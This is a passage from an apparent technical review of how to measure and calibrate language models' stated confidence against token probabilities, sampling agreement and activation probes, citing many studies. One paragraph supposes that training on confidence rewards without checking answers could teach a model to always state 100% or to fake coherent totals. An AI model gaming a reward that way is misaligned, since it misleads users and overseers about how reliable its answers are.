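The method recovers what a person believes, even if the belief is wrong. In Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment, participants saw 20 tosses of a coin and gave the probability that it was a false coin, one that tended to repeat its last result. Their average report was 60.8%, and the correction changed it only to 60.3%. The right calculation gave 45.9%, so nearly all the error was in their beliefs. If a language model's beliefs are inflated, this correction will leave them inflated.

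A researcher would try the method on a model by asking it for the chances of dice rolls, plotting its replies against the true chances, and using the curve to correct its stated confidence about facts. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) reports data that could supply such a curve. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B for intuitive probabilities of 1,728 dice events, such as eight rolls of a ten-sided die adding up to more than 15. Its replies correlated with the true chances at 0.80. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by 13 percentage points on average.

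These errors may come from arithmetic as well as from reporting. A person who reads that a gamble pays on two faces of a ten-sided die knows the chance is 20%, but a model may miscalculate the chance of a total from eight rolls. When Zhu and colleagues showed the model both events together and let it reason first, its probabilities became more accurate and more coherent. If a model calculated every chance correctly and reported it faithfully, the line would be straight and the correction would change nothing, even if the same model stated 95% confidence in factual answers that were right 80% of the time.

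No published study seems to have tested whether a model's report function for dice also holds for facts. People may treat known and unknown chances differently, and Kothiyal and colleagues note that decision theorists disagree about how much of that difference comes from belief. A researcher could estimate the report function from dice and check whether correcting for it brings stated confidence on labelled questions closer to accuracy. Success would be useful, but failure would be hard to interpret, because either the report function could have changed or the model's beliefs about facts could be too high.

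Researchers can also compare uncertain facts with known chances by having a model choose between bets. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) has models choose between a p% chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a phrase. The value of p at which a model switches its choice serves as a numerical probability for the phrase. A researcher could replace the phrase with a bet that the model's own answer is right. But the study reports that models' decisions under this kind of uncertainty are unstable.

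Some failures of the method show up before anyone applies it to facts. Sonnemans and Offerman excluded 3 of their 21 participants because their reports sometimes fell as the known chance rose, which makes the curve impossible to invert. A model's curve could have the same fault. It could also differ between dice, cards and coloured balls, which would leave little reason to expect it to hold for facts.

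### Comparing rival answers

The probabilities of incompatible answers to a question can't add up to more than 100%, so a higher total shows that a model's stated confidence is inflated. If a model gives 90% to each of three incompatible answers, the total is 270%, and dividing each 90% by 2.7 gives 33%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose this correction by a common factor. Their full method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), also needs a list that includes every answer the model treats as plausible.

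They attribute the inflation to suggestibility, the model's tendency to accept any claim in the prompt when it knows little about the topic. In a trial with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, total confidence was higher on average for questions the model answered wrongly, as this explanation predicts. But many of the wrong answers had confidence near zero, so suggestibility can't account for every error.

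The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question and produce several rival answers, called distractors.
2. Ask for its confidence in each answer in a separate conversation. If the model saw them together, it could make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic.
3. Use a small language model that detects entailment and contradiction to compare the answers. Give less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer.
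4. Divide the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.

Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to each of three answers about an actor's birth year: "1980", "1990", and "in the year 1990". The last two mean the same thing, so each counts half. The total is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.8, and the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.9 / 1.8 = 50%, instead of the 33% it would be if all three counted fully. If the model had given 90% to 1980 and 5% to each of two other distinct answers, the total would be 1 and the confidence in 1980 would stay at 90%.

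Most of the published results use the probability the model gives to the token "yes" when asked whether an answer is right, instead of a stated number. With this signal, normalisation lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. AUROC can rise because normalisation gives two answers at 90% different corrected values if only one has a strong rival. The full method also averages in how often repeated samples give the same answer, which brought ECE to 0.097 and AUROC to 0.879. Without the weighting for overlap, normalisation alone raised ECE from 0.240 to 0.358.

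The results for stated numbers are weaker. This table shows them for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for leading models.

| Signal | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with a list of guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Stated confidence, normalised | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
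| Normalised and averaged with agreement | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Agreement among samples alone | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Normalising stated confidence gave a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than asking for several guesses with a confidence for each, but it hardly changed how well the stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. For both models, agreement among samples gave a better ranking. Normalising would therefore do little to help a user set aside the least reliable answers.

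This method also doesn't correct a model that is confidently wrong. If a model gives 95% to a wrong answer and 2% to each of two competing answers, the total is 99%, so the 95% doesn't change.

The assumption of a common factor may also be wrong. The invented model's error is closer to a fixed shift in log-odds. Suppose a model's beliefs in three answers are 80%, 10% and 10%. If it adds 1.5 to the log-odds of each, it will state 95%, 33% and 33%. Dividing by the total of 161% turns the 95% into 59%, which is far too low. A researcher who assumes a shift can instead find the shift that brings the total to 100%, which here recovers the 80%. Testing both corrections on any available labelled task would show which fits the model better.

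If the corrected confidence keeps falling as the researcher adds rival answers, that is one sign of a problem, because the correction then depends on the length of the list as well as on the model's confidence. A total near 100% doesn't guarantee that the correction worked, since a model that firmly holds a mistaken belief also produces such a total.

### Asking forecasters about one another

Suppose a group judges whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. Many know only that it is the state's largest city, which makes "yes" seem likely, while a few know that the capital is Springfield. Their average probability for "yes" might be 60%. Forecasting researchers often push averages away from 50%, which would make this forecast worse. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, instead push the average away from the group's shared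 starting point.

They estimate this starting point, or prior, by asking each person for a forecast and for a guess at the others' average forecast. The method assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and then receives private information, and that each person's information is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. People whose information points to "no" will expect others to lean the same way, but less strongly. Only someone without private information will expect the others' average to equal their own forecast. A straight line through the answers therefore reveals the prior:

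guess about others = b₀ + b₁ × own forecast

The guess and the forecast are equal where the forecast is b₀/(1 − b₁). If b₀ is 0.35 and b₁ is 0.5, the prior is 70%. The average forecast of 60% is below this, so the private information points towards "no". The correction is

log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(average) + γ × [log-odds(average) − log-odds(prior)]

With γ = 1.5, the average of 60% becomes 44%. Pushing the 60% away from 50% with the same strength would give 73%. The method needs no labelled questions for the task, but γ has to come from earlier research.

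Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 908 tasks, each with about 80 to 100 people. The average forecast was above 50% for 263 false statements, and the method lowered it for 223 of them. It also lowered the average for 146 of the 415 true statements where it was above 50%. At γ = 1.5, the method's overall Brier score was 0.056 lower than the score from pushing forecasts away from 50%. The gains came from statements about science and state capitals, with little difference on art prices and American football. In two further tasks, the estimated prior was below 0 or above 100%, a clear sign of failure. Almost everyone knew the answer in those tasks, so their forecasts varied too little to fit a reliable line.

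### Why language models make a poor crowd

A user could put the same two questions to several language models, but the models are unlikely to have independent information. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events from the prediction platform Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. It was 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

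If N forecasters have errors of equal variance with a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. For three forecasters, this factor is 0.47 when the correlation is 0.2 and 0.85 when it is 0.77. In the second case, adding more equally correlated models could not bring the factor below 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because Spiro compares all the forecasts with the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both said 50% before a coin toss would make identical errors. The correlation therefore overstates how much of the models' error is shared bias.

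Similar information weakens the method of Peker and Wilkening in particular. If all the models have learned much the same facts, their forecasts differ mostly by noise, so the gap between the average and the estimated prior is also mostly noise, which γ amplifies. Repeated samples from one model make an even worse crowd because they all draw on the same weights. If the model's guess about the others copies its own forecast, the slope b₁ is 1 and the formula for the prior divides by zero, so a slope close to 1 is another sign that the estimate may be unreliable.

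Shared mistakes also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and models with the same developer or base architecture, so replacing weak models with better ones may not make a group more diverse.

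Choosing models for diversity helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more diverse groups of models gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable but less diverse groups on all ten question sets. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9.

The usefulness of agreement between models also depends on the type of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement was a strong guide to the right answer in competition mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ. It estimated shared errors at close to zero there, compared with 3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 14% on MMLU-Pro, where having only ten options forces wrong answers to coincide. Comparing models' answers is therefore more useful for open calculations than for multiple-choice questions with one tempting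 wrong option.

### When the model changes

If a company updates its model but keeps the old map, it is also applying the map to a model it was not fitted to. Shen compared ways of fitting temperatures on the 14 combinations of model and question set where temperature scaling was feasible. A single temperature for all of them gave an average ECE of 0.157, and one temperature per question set gave 0.155. Fitting a separate temperature to each combination reduced it to 0.072. Ma and colleagues also applied a map fitted to a Llama model to a Qwen model, and the reverse. Both maps improved calibration on GSMHard, but the map fitted to Qwen made Llama's calibration substantially worse on GSM8K.

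Asking an updated model the same questions as before can reveal a change in how it reports confidence. If it used to state 95% for half its answers and now does so for a fifth, the old map from stated confidence to accuracy may no longer hold. But the map can also fail when the pattern is unchanged, because accuracy can improve while stated confidence stays the same. Ruling this out requires marking the updated model's answers.

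Training a model on its confidence reports can more directly make an old map wrong, even when the training succeeds. If the invented model learns to state 80% for answers where it used to state 95%, the old map would turn this accurate 80% into 50%.

Such training may carry over to new tasks better than a borrowed map, but the evidence is limited. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Its method had the lowest ECE and Brier scores of those it compared on GPQA and TriviaQA, which were not used in training, though some miscalibration remained. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that such methods usually train ability and confidence in the same weights. It instead trains a separate model to predict success from the main model's attempts, so the main model can be trained for the task alone.

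These methods all check the model's answers during training. Rewarding confidence without checking the answers could make that confidence uninformative. If higher stated confidence earned a higher reward, the model could learn to state 100% every time. A reward for coherence would be safer but could fail in the same way. A model could learn to give 98% to its first answer and 1% to each of two rivals, whether or not the first answer was right. The total would always be 100%, so comparing rival answers would no longer reveal any overconfidence.

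## Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities and repeated sampling

Two other signals don't require a model to describe its own certainty: the probability it computes for the words of its answer, and how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times. A user who can get these signals needs to know how well they predict whether an answer is correct, how much computation they take, and whether stated confidence adds any information beyond them.

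### How each signal works

When a model chooses from a list of options, its output layer gives each option a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of option i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over all options

Zhang and colleagues use the raw probability of the chosen option. Kumaran first divides every logit by a temperature T, fitted on separate labelled questions. For four models that answered without reasoning, the best T was between 3.4 and 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. If a model gives one option 97% and each of three others 1%, a T of 4 turns the 97% into 51%. If a single other option had the remaining 3%, the same T would turn the 97% into 70%. Unlike temperature scaling of a stated number, this correction can therefore change how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

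For an answer in free text, researchers often average the probabilities of its tokens. The average can be low because the model spreads probability over several wordings, even if they all state the same fact. The model computes token probabilities anyway, but the user needs access to them. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, got them for Gemini 3 Flash through an internal interface but had none for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-oss-120B.

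A researcher can also use one more short request to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "true". Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a version of this method, with "yes" in place of "true", for most of their work on rival answers. The method avoids the wording problem, and the probability varies continuously, whereas a stated number would be rounded. However, the suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe can inflate the probability.

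Agreement among repeated samples, often called self-consistency, needs only the model's text. The user asks the same question K times with some randomness, takes the most common answer, and calculates the share of samples that gave it. This requires generating K − 1 more full answers than asking once.

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so semantic entropy groups them by meaning. Zhang and colleagues draw five responses, use a small language model to group those that mean the same, and measure how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Someone without token probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. If three of five samples name Vienna as a composer's birthplace and two name Graz, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If one of those two names Linz instead, the entropy rises to 1.37 bits, although Vienna's share is still 60%. Semantic entropy describes the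 question as a whole, so it can't help a user choose between Vienna and Graz.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or one short request |
| Probability of the chosen answer | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Agreement among K samples | Text | K − 1 more full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities for the weighted version | Several more full answers, plus grouping them by meaning |

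Token probability can be informative when stated confidence is nearly constant. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested how well Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, identified food in degraded photographs. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in each of the 19 conditions. On badly pixelated photographs, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. Each condition had only 100 photographs, however, and the model misidentified just eight of the badly pixelated ones. It misidentified only one undegraded photograph, so the AUROCs for that condition, 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence, show only where that one error ranked.

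The worst failure was on very dark photographs, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22% but the average token probability fell by only about 6 percentage points and stated confidence by 3. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model, because no threshold on either measure would have been safe.

### Testing whether one signal makes another redundant

Comparing AUROCs helps a user choose a single signal, but a user who has both also needs to know whether the weaker one adds information to the stronger one. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, tested this for economic forecasts by regressing actual American growth on the predictions of two models at once. If the second prediction adds nothing once the first is in the regression, the first encompasses the second. The encompassing test is an efficiency test in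 which the extra information is another forecast.

For stated confidence s and token probability t, the regression is

log-odds(probability of being right) = α + β₁ × log-odds(s) + β₂ × log-odds(t)

If β₁ is zero, token probability encompasses stated confidence. If both slopes are above zero, both signals help, and the fitted equation is also the recalibration map that combines them. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) compares two forecasts of recessions three months ahead using nearly the same regression, but with a function based on the bell curve instead of the logistic function. The new method's forecast had a slope of 0.630, while a standard method's forecast from the same data had a slope of 0.003, indistinguishable from zero.

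Some versions of the test fix the first slope at 1 or require the two slopes to sum to 1. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) shows that these restricted versions can mislead when a forecast poorly reflects the information behind it. For example, if stated confidence is too extreme, averaging it with almost any flatter signal will improve it, even if that signal adds no new information. Leaving both slopes free avoids this problem, which matters for stated confidence because its scale is usually wrong.

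Suppose the invented model's token probability is either high or low, and that it is high for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones at every level of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right, all answers | Right, high token probability | Right, low token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 89% | 57% |
| 90% | 65% | 79% | 38% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 30% | 46% | 13% |

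Stated confidence adds information to token probability, even though it is the weaker predictor on its own. Token probability alone has an AUROC of 0.70 and stated confidence alone has 0.66, but the two together reach 0.77. The best achievable Brier score is 0.196 with stated confidence, 0.182 with token probability and 0.167 with both. In the regression, stated confidence keeps a slope of about 0.9. If it were just a noisy copy of token probability, it could still have an AUROC well above 0.5 on its own, but its slope would be zero, because answers with the same token probability would be right equally often at every stated value.

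A positive slope doesn't prove that a signal contains a different kind of information. In Clements and Harvey's simulations, a forecast that was irrelevant in itself became useful when it was correlated with something the other forecast had left out. Two noisy readings of the same evidence would also both get positive slopes. The reason for a positive slope doesn't matter to someone who only wants better probabilities.

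### Does stated confidence track correctness or commitment?

Kumaran ran this kind of regression in the study introduced earlier, in which models rated an answer and later either committed to it or abstained by replying "I don't know". The design is adapted from experiments in which a rat judges a mixture of smells and then decides whether to wait for a reward or give up and start again. Each model answered, rated its answer and decided in three separate requests. The second and third requests included the model's answer, and the first two didn't mention the later decision.

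The four models that answered without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options, and science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which had ten options. Each model gave its confidence as one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and as a number from 0 to 100. Token probability had the highest AUROC for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set.

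| Questions and model | Labelled confidence | Numeric confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
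| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

When all three signals were included in one regression, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness. The two forms of stated confidence each added a median of about 2%, though on MMLU-Pro the labels added 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen. The three signals together predicted correctness only modestly, so these percentages are shares of a small total.

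Stated confidence labels predicted whether the model would abstain better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. Their AUROC was higher for abstention than for correctness in all eight combinations, by a median of 0.13. For token probability, the median difference was only 0.02. The standard prompt urged caution, but the pattern was the same with a neutral prompt, which cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

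Such a difference can arise even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's beliefs are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and it commits to its answer whenever its belief is above 70%. Its confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.72. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when that estimate is low. In the second, stated confidence also contains a disposition to stand by the answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

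To separate them, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token probability and kept the residual, the part the line did not predict. If stated confidence is only a noisy estimate, the residual should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If it also contains a disposition to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. For the labels, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, about chance. In the reverse calculation, the part of token probability not shared with the labels still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

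This test uses token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence. Token probability has to capture most of the information about correctness that stated confidence contains, though it can be an imperfect measure of the evidence. The joint regressions suggest that it did capture most of that information for these four models.

The test also assumes that the noise in an honest estimate affects only the rating, which is harder to defend. Suppose the model rereads its answer, sincerely but imperfectly estimates its chance of being right, and uses that estimate for both the rating and the decision whether to abstain. Errors in the estimate would then predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a disposition to commit from a mistaken belief that the model acts on. Kumaran's experiments on internal activity also link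 stated confidence to the later decision, but a belief that guides action would produce such a link too.

In either case, stated confidence may reveal more about the model's belief than its poor record at predicting correctness suggests. There is good reason to use it to predict whether an agent will go ahead with an answer, but for models like these, token probability is a better guide to whether the answer is right.

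### Why reasoning models are different

Token probability loses its advantage in reasoning models. Kumaran repeated the study with four of these models, using only labelled confidence and adding two harder question sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available.

| Model and questions | Labelled confidence | Token probability |
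|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The reason is that a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before it writes the answer token. If its chain of thought ends with "so it must be C", the next token will be C with a probability near 100%, however doubtful the earlier steps were. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

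P(answer) = sum over chains of P(chain) × P(answer given that chain)

The answer token's probability gives only the last factor, for one chain. If a model would reach C in six chains out of ten and D in the other four, its answer token can have a probability near 100% every time. Repeated sampling would reveal the 60–40 split.

To test the model before it settled on an answer, Kumaran cut its reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for its current answer. This worked reasonably well for Gemini on the easier datasets. On SuperGPQA, the model often had not reached an answer by that point, and the AUROC was only about 0.52. Measuring the probability after the full chain of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.58. The residual analysis is less convincing for reasoning models because its proxy for evidence is so weak.

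Gemini's results on MMLU-Pro show why the encompassing test is more useful than a ranking. Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.74 against 0.68), but adding it to stated confidence contributed only 0.3% of the variation that the two signals explained together. However, the regression used probabilities instead of log-odds, so it may have missed differences among values clustered near 100%.

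### What a second sample adds

Sampling is expensive with reasoning models because each sample requires another full chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much each extra sample helps. They drew ten responses per question from three open models on 17 sets of questions, then simulated smaller budgets by picking some of the ten at random. They compared agreement, the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, and an equal mix of the two:

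combined score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average stated confidence

The table gives the average AUROC in each field. "Science" includes health and economics, and "humanities" includes law, business and psychology.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
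| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, the combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight, and it did so in 14 of the 17 question sets. Eight-sample agreement was slightly better on law and on a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, and the average of eight stated confidences was slightly better on GPQA. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight raised the combined score's AUROC by only about 0.02 outside mathematics.

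The exact weight hardly mattered, probably because two samples can only give an agreement of 100% or 50%. If stated confidence is always between 80% and 100%, any weight on agreement above about 0.29 ranks every answer on which the samples agree above every answer on which they disagree. Stated confidence then only orders the answers within each group, which agreement between two samples is too coarse to do. This makes stated confidence most useful when there are few samples. Del and colleagues found that as the number of samples grew, the two signals became more correlated and combining them helped less.

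In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests of GPT-4.1, an equal average of stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers ranked answers worse than agreement alone. Stated confidence was a much weaker signal, and a regression on labelled questions would have given it less weight.

Del and colleagues had the model reread its full chain of thought and judge how likely its answer was to be right. This took extra computation but worked only about as well as asking the model to state its confidence with the answer. The best version had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, against 0.732 for the direct request, and was slightly worse in science. Drawing a second sample and combining the signals helped more.

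### Training a model to state what sampling reveals

Training could in principle let a model's stated confidence convey the information that now takes ten samples to get. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence on TriviaQA was at the ceiling for 98% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli preregistered a plan to have the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then train it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching false answers, Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, which left 1,107.

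On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required stopping. The filter had removed almost every example with a low target, so the model learned to state high confidence for everything.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 of a token-probability measure from the original model. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so learning the format was not enough. But the trained model used little more than two confidence values. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and answers given 5% were right 22% of the time. Recalibration can correct those two numbers, but a user still couldn't pick out the most reliable tenth of the answers. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points.

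The training targets also depended on the answer key, not only on the model's consistency, because they were computed by counting right answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an agreement of 100%, but its target here would be 5%. A user without the answers therefore could not achieve the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for ten samples by measuring agreement. The experiment is better understood as training a model to predict its own correctness from labelled examples.

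On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the cause is unclear because the answer format also changed and software could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers. The AUROC improvement needs replication on other models because it comes from an unregistered change to one small model.

### Choosing signals by access and budget

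| Access | One answer per question | Two or more answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence | Agreement combined with stated confidence |
| Token probabilities, model answers directly | Probability of the chosen option; probability of "true" for open questions | Add agreement, or semantic entropy for answers with varied wording |
| Token probabilities, model reasons first | Stated confidence, with token probability as a possible addition | Agreement combined with stated confidence |

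These are starting points to test on labelled questions. The user can collect every signal that is practical to collect on the same questions, fit the regression on half of them, and check on the other half whether each signal lowers the Brier score. This doesn't take much data. By the earlier estimate, each extra slope adds about 0.2/n to the expected score, or 0.002 with 100 questions, while adding stated confidence to token probability lowers the score by about 0.015 in the invented data.

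The combined score still needs a recalibration map, because an average of agreement and stated confidence is not a probability of being right. As with averaged reports, the map has to be fitted with the same number of samples as the real application uses, since 100% agreement between two samples is much weaker evidence than 100% agreement among ten.

If no labelled questions are available, an equal mix is reasonable for a reasoning model. For short factual questions answered without reasoning, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results support using agreement alone. No mix will catch a mistake that the model makes every time in confident wording, so where such mistakes would be harmful, some answers need checking against an outside source even when the signals are high.

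A user with a tight budget could also draw a second sample only for some questions. If the invented model answered again only when it stated less than 95% confidence, this would halve the number of second samples. But the model stated 95% confidence in 100 of its 315 wrong answers, and it would not answer those questions again.

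## Comparing stated confidence with readings of the model's internal activity

Someone with access to a model's weights can estimate whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so some researchers conclude that models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

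### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer updates. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, built probes for correctness in a typical way:

1. Run the model on labelled questions and save its activations. They used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, at every fifth layer.
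2. Mark each of the model's answers as right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Fit a logistic regression with a weight for each number in the activation: log-odds(probability of being right) = α + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.
4. Add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation.
5. Fit on nine-tenths of the questions, test on the rest, and repeat until every question has been in the test part once. Choose the strength of the penalty by a further split inside the nine-tenths, so that the test questions have no influence on it.

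Regularisation and held-out testing matter because a probe has so many weights. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations of 2,560 numbers to predict whether a model would pass each of 444 programming tasks. With more weights than tasks, the probe could fit any pattern of passes and failures exactly, even a random one. On held-out tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.881.

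*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler probe that needs no regression. It averages the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, and takes the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The direction is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1). A new activation of (5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (2.5, 1), so its score is (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3. The score is positive, so the activation is on the side of the right answers.

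### Giving both signals the same labels

The logistic probe is Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. Comparing its ECE with that of raw stated confidence is unfair because only the probe has learned from labelled questions. For the invented model, Platt scaling fits two numbers and lowers the ECE of stated confidence from 0.21 to 0.01. A probe with an ECE of 0.03 would look seven times better than the raw confidence but would have a higher ECE than the rescaled confidence.

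AUROC is a fairer measure because Platt scaling doesn't change it. But a probe can still raise its AUROC by learning which topics the model often gets wrong, and a recalibration map could learn this too if it were given the question. Testing on a new kind of question helps, because what the probe learned about topics is then less likely to apply.

Cencerrado and colleagues ran this test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared stated confidence, a probe, and a predictor given only the text of the question, converted into numbers by an unrelated OpenAI model. They trained the probe and the text predictor on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to other questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

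| Questions | Stated confidence | Text predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, the text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good score on familiar questions doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. The probe did better on new factual questions and simple arithmetic, but no method worked well on GSM8K. Stated confidence sometimes beat the probe, as it did for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on simple arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835) and GSM8K (0.598 against 0.499).

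The probe worked well with only 160 labeled training questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on more than 48,000. The variety of the questions mattered more than their number. Probes trained on narrow sets, such as questions about medals or birth years, mostly pointed in unrelated directions and transferred unevenly, which suggests that they had partly learned cues specific to each set.

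Probes can transfer between mathematics datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe for deciding when a reasoning model should give up on a problem. When trained on GSM8K, the probe did almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as one trained there, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. The failure in Cencerrado's test may therefore be due to the difference between trivia and mathematics.

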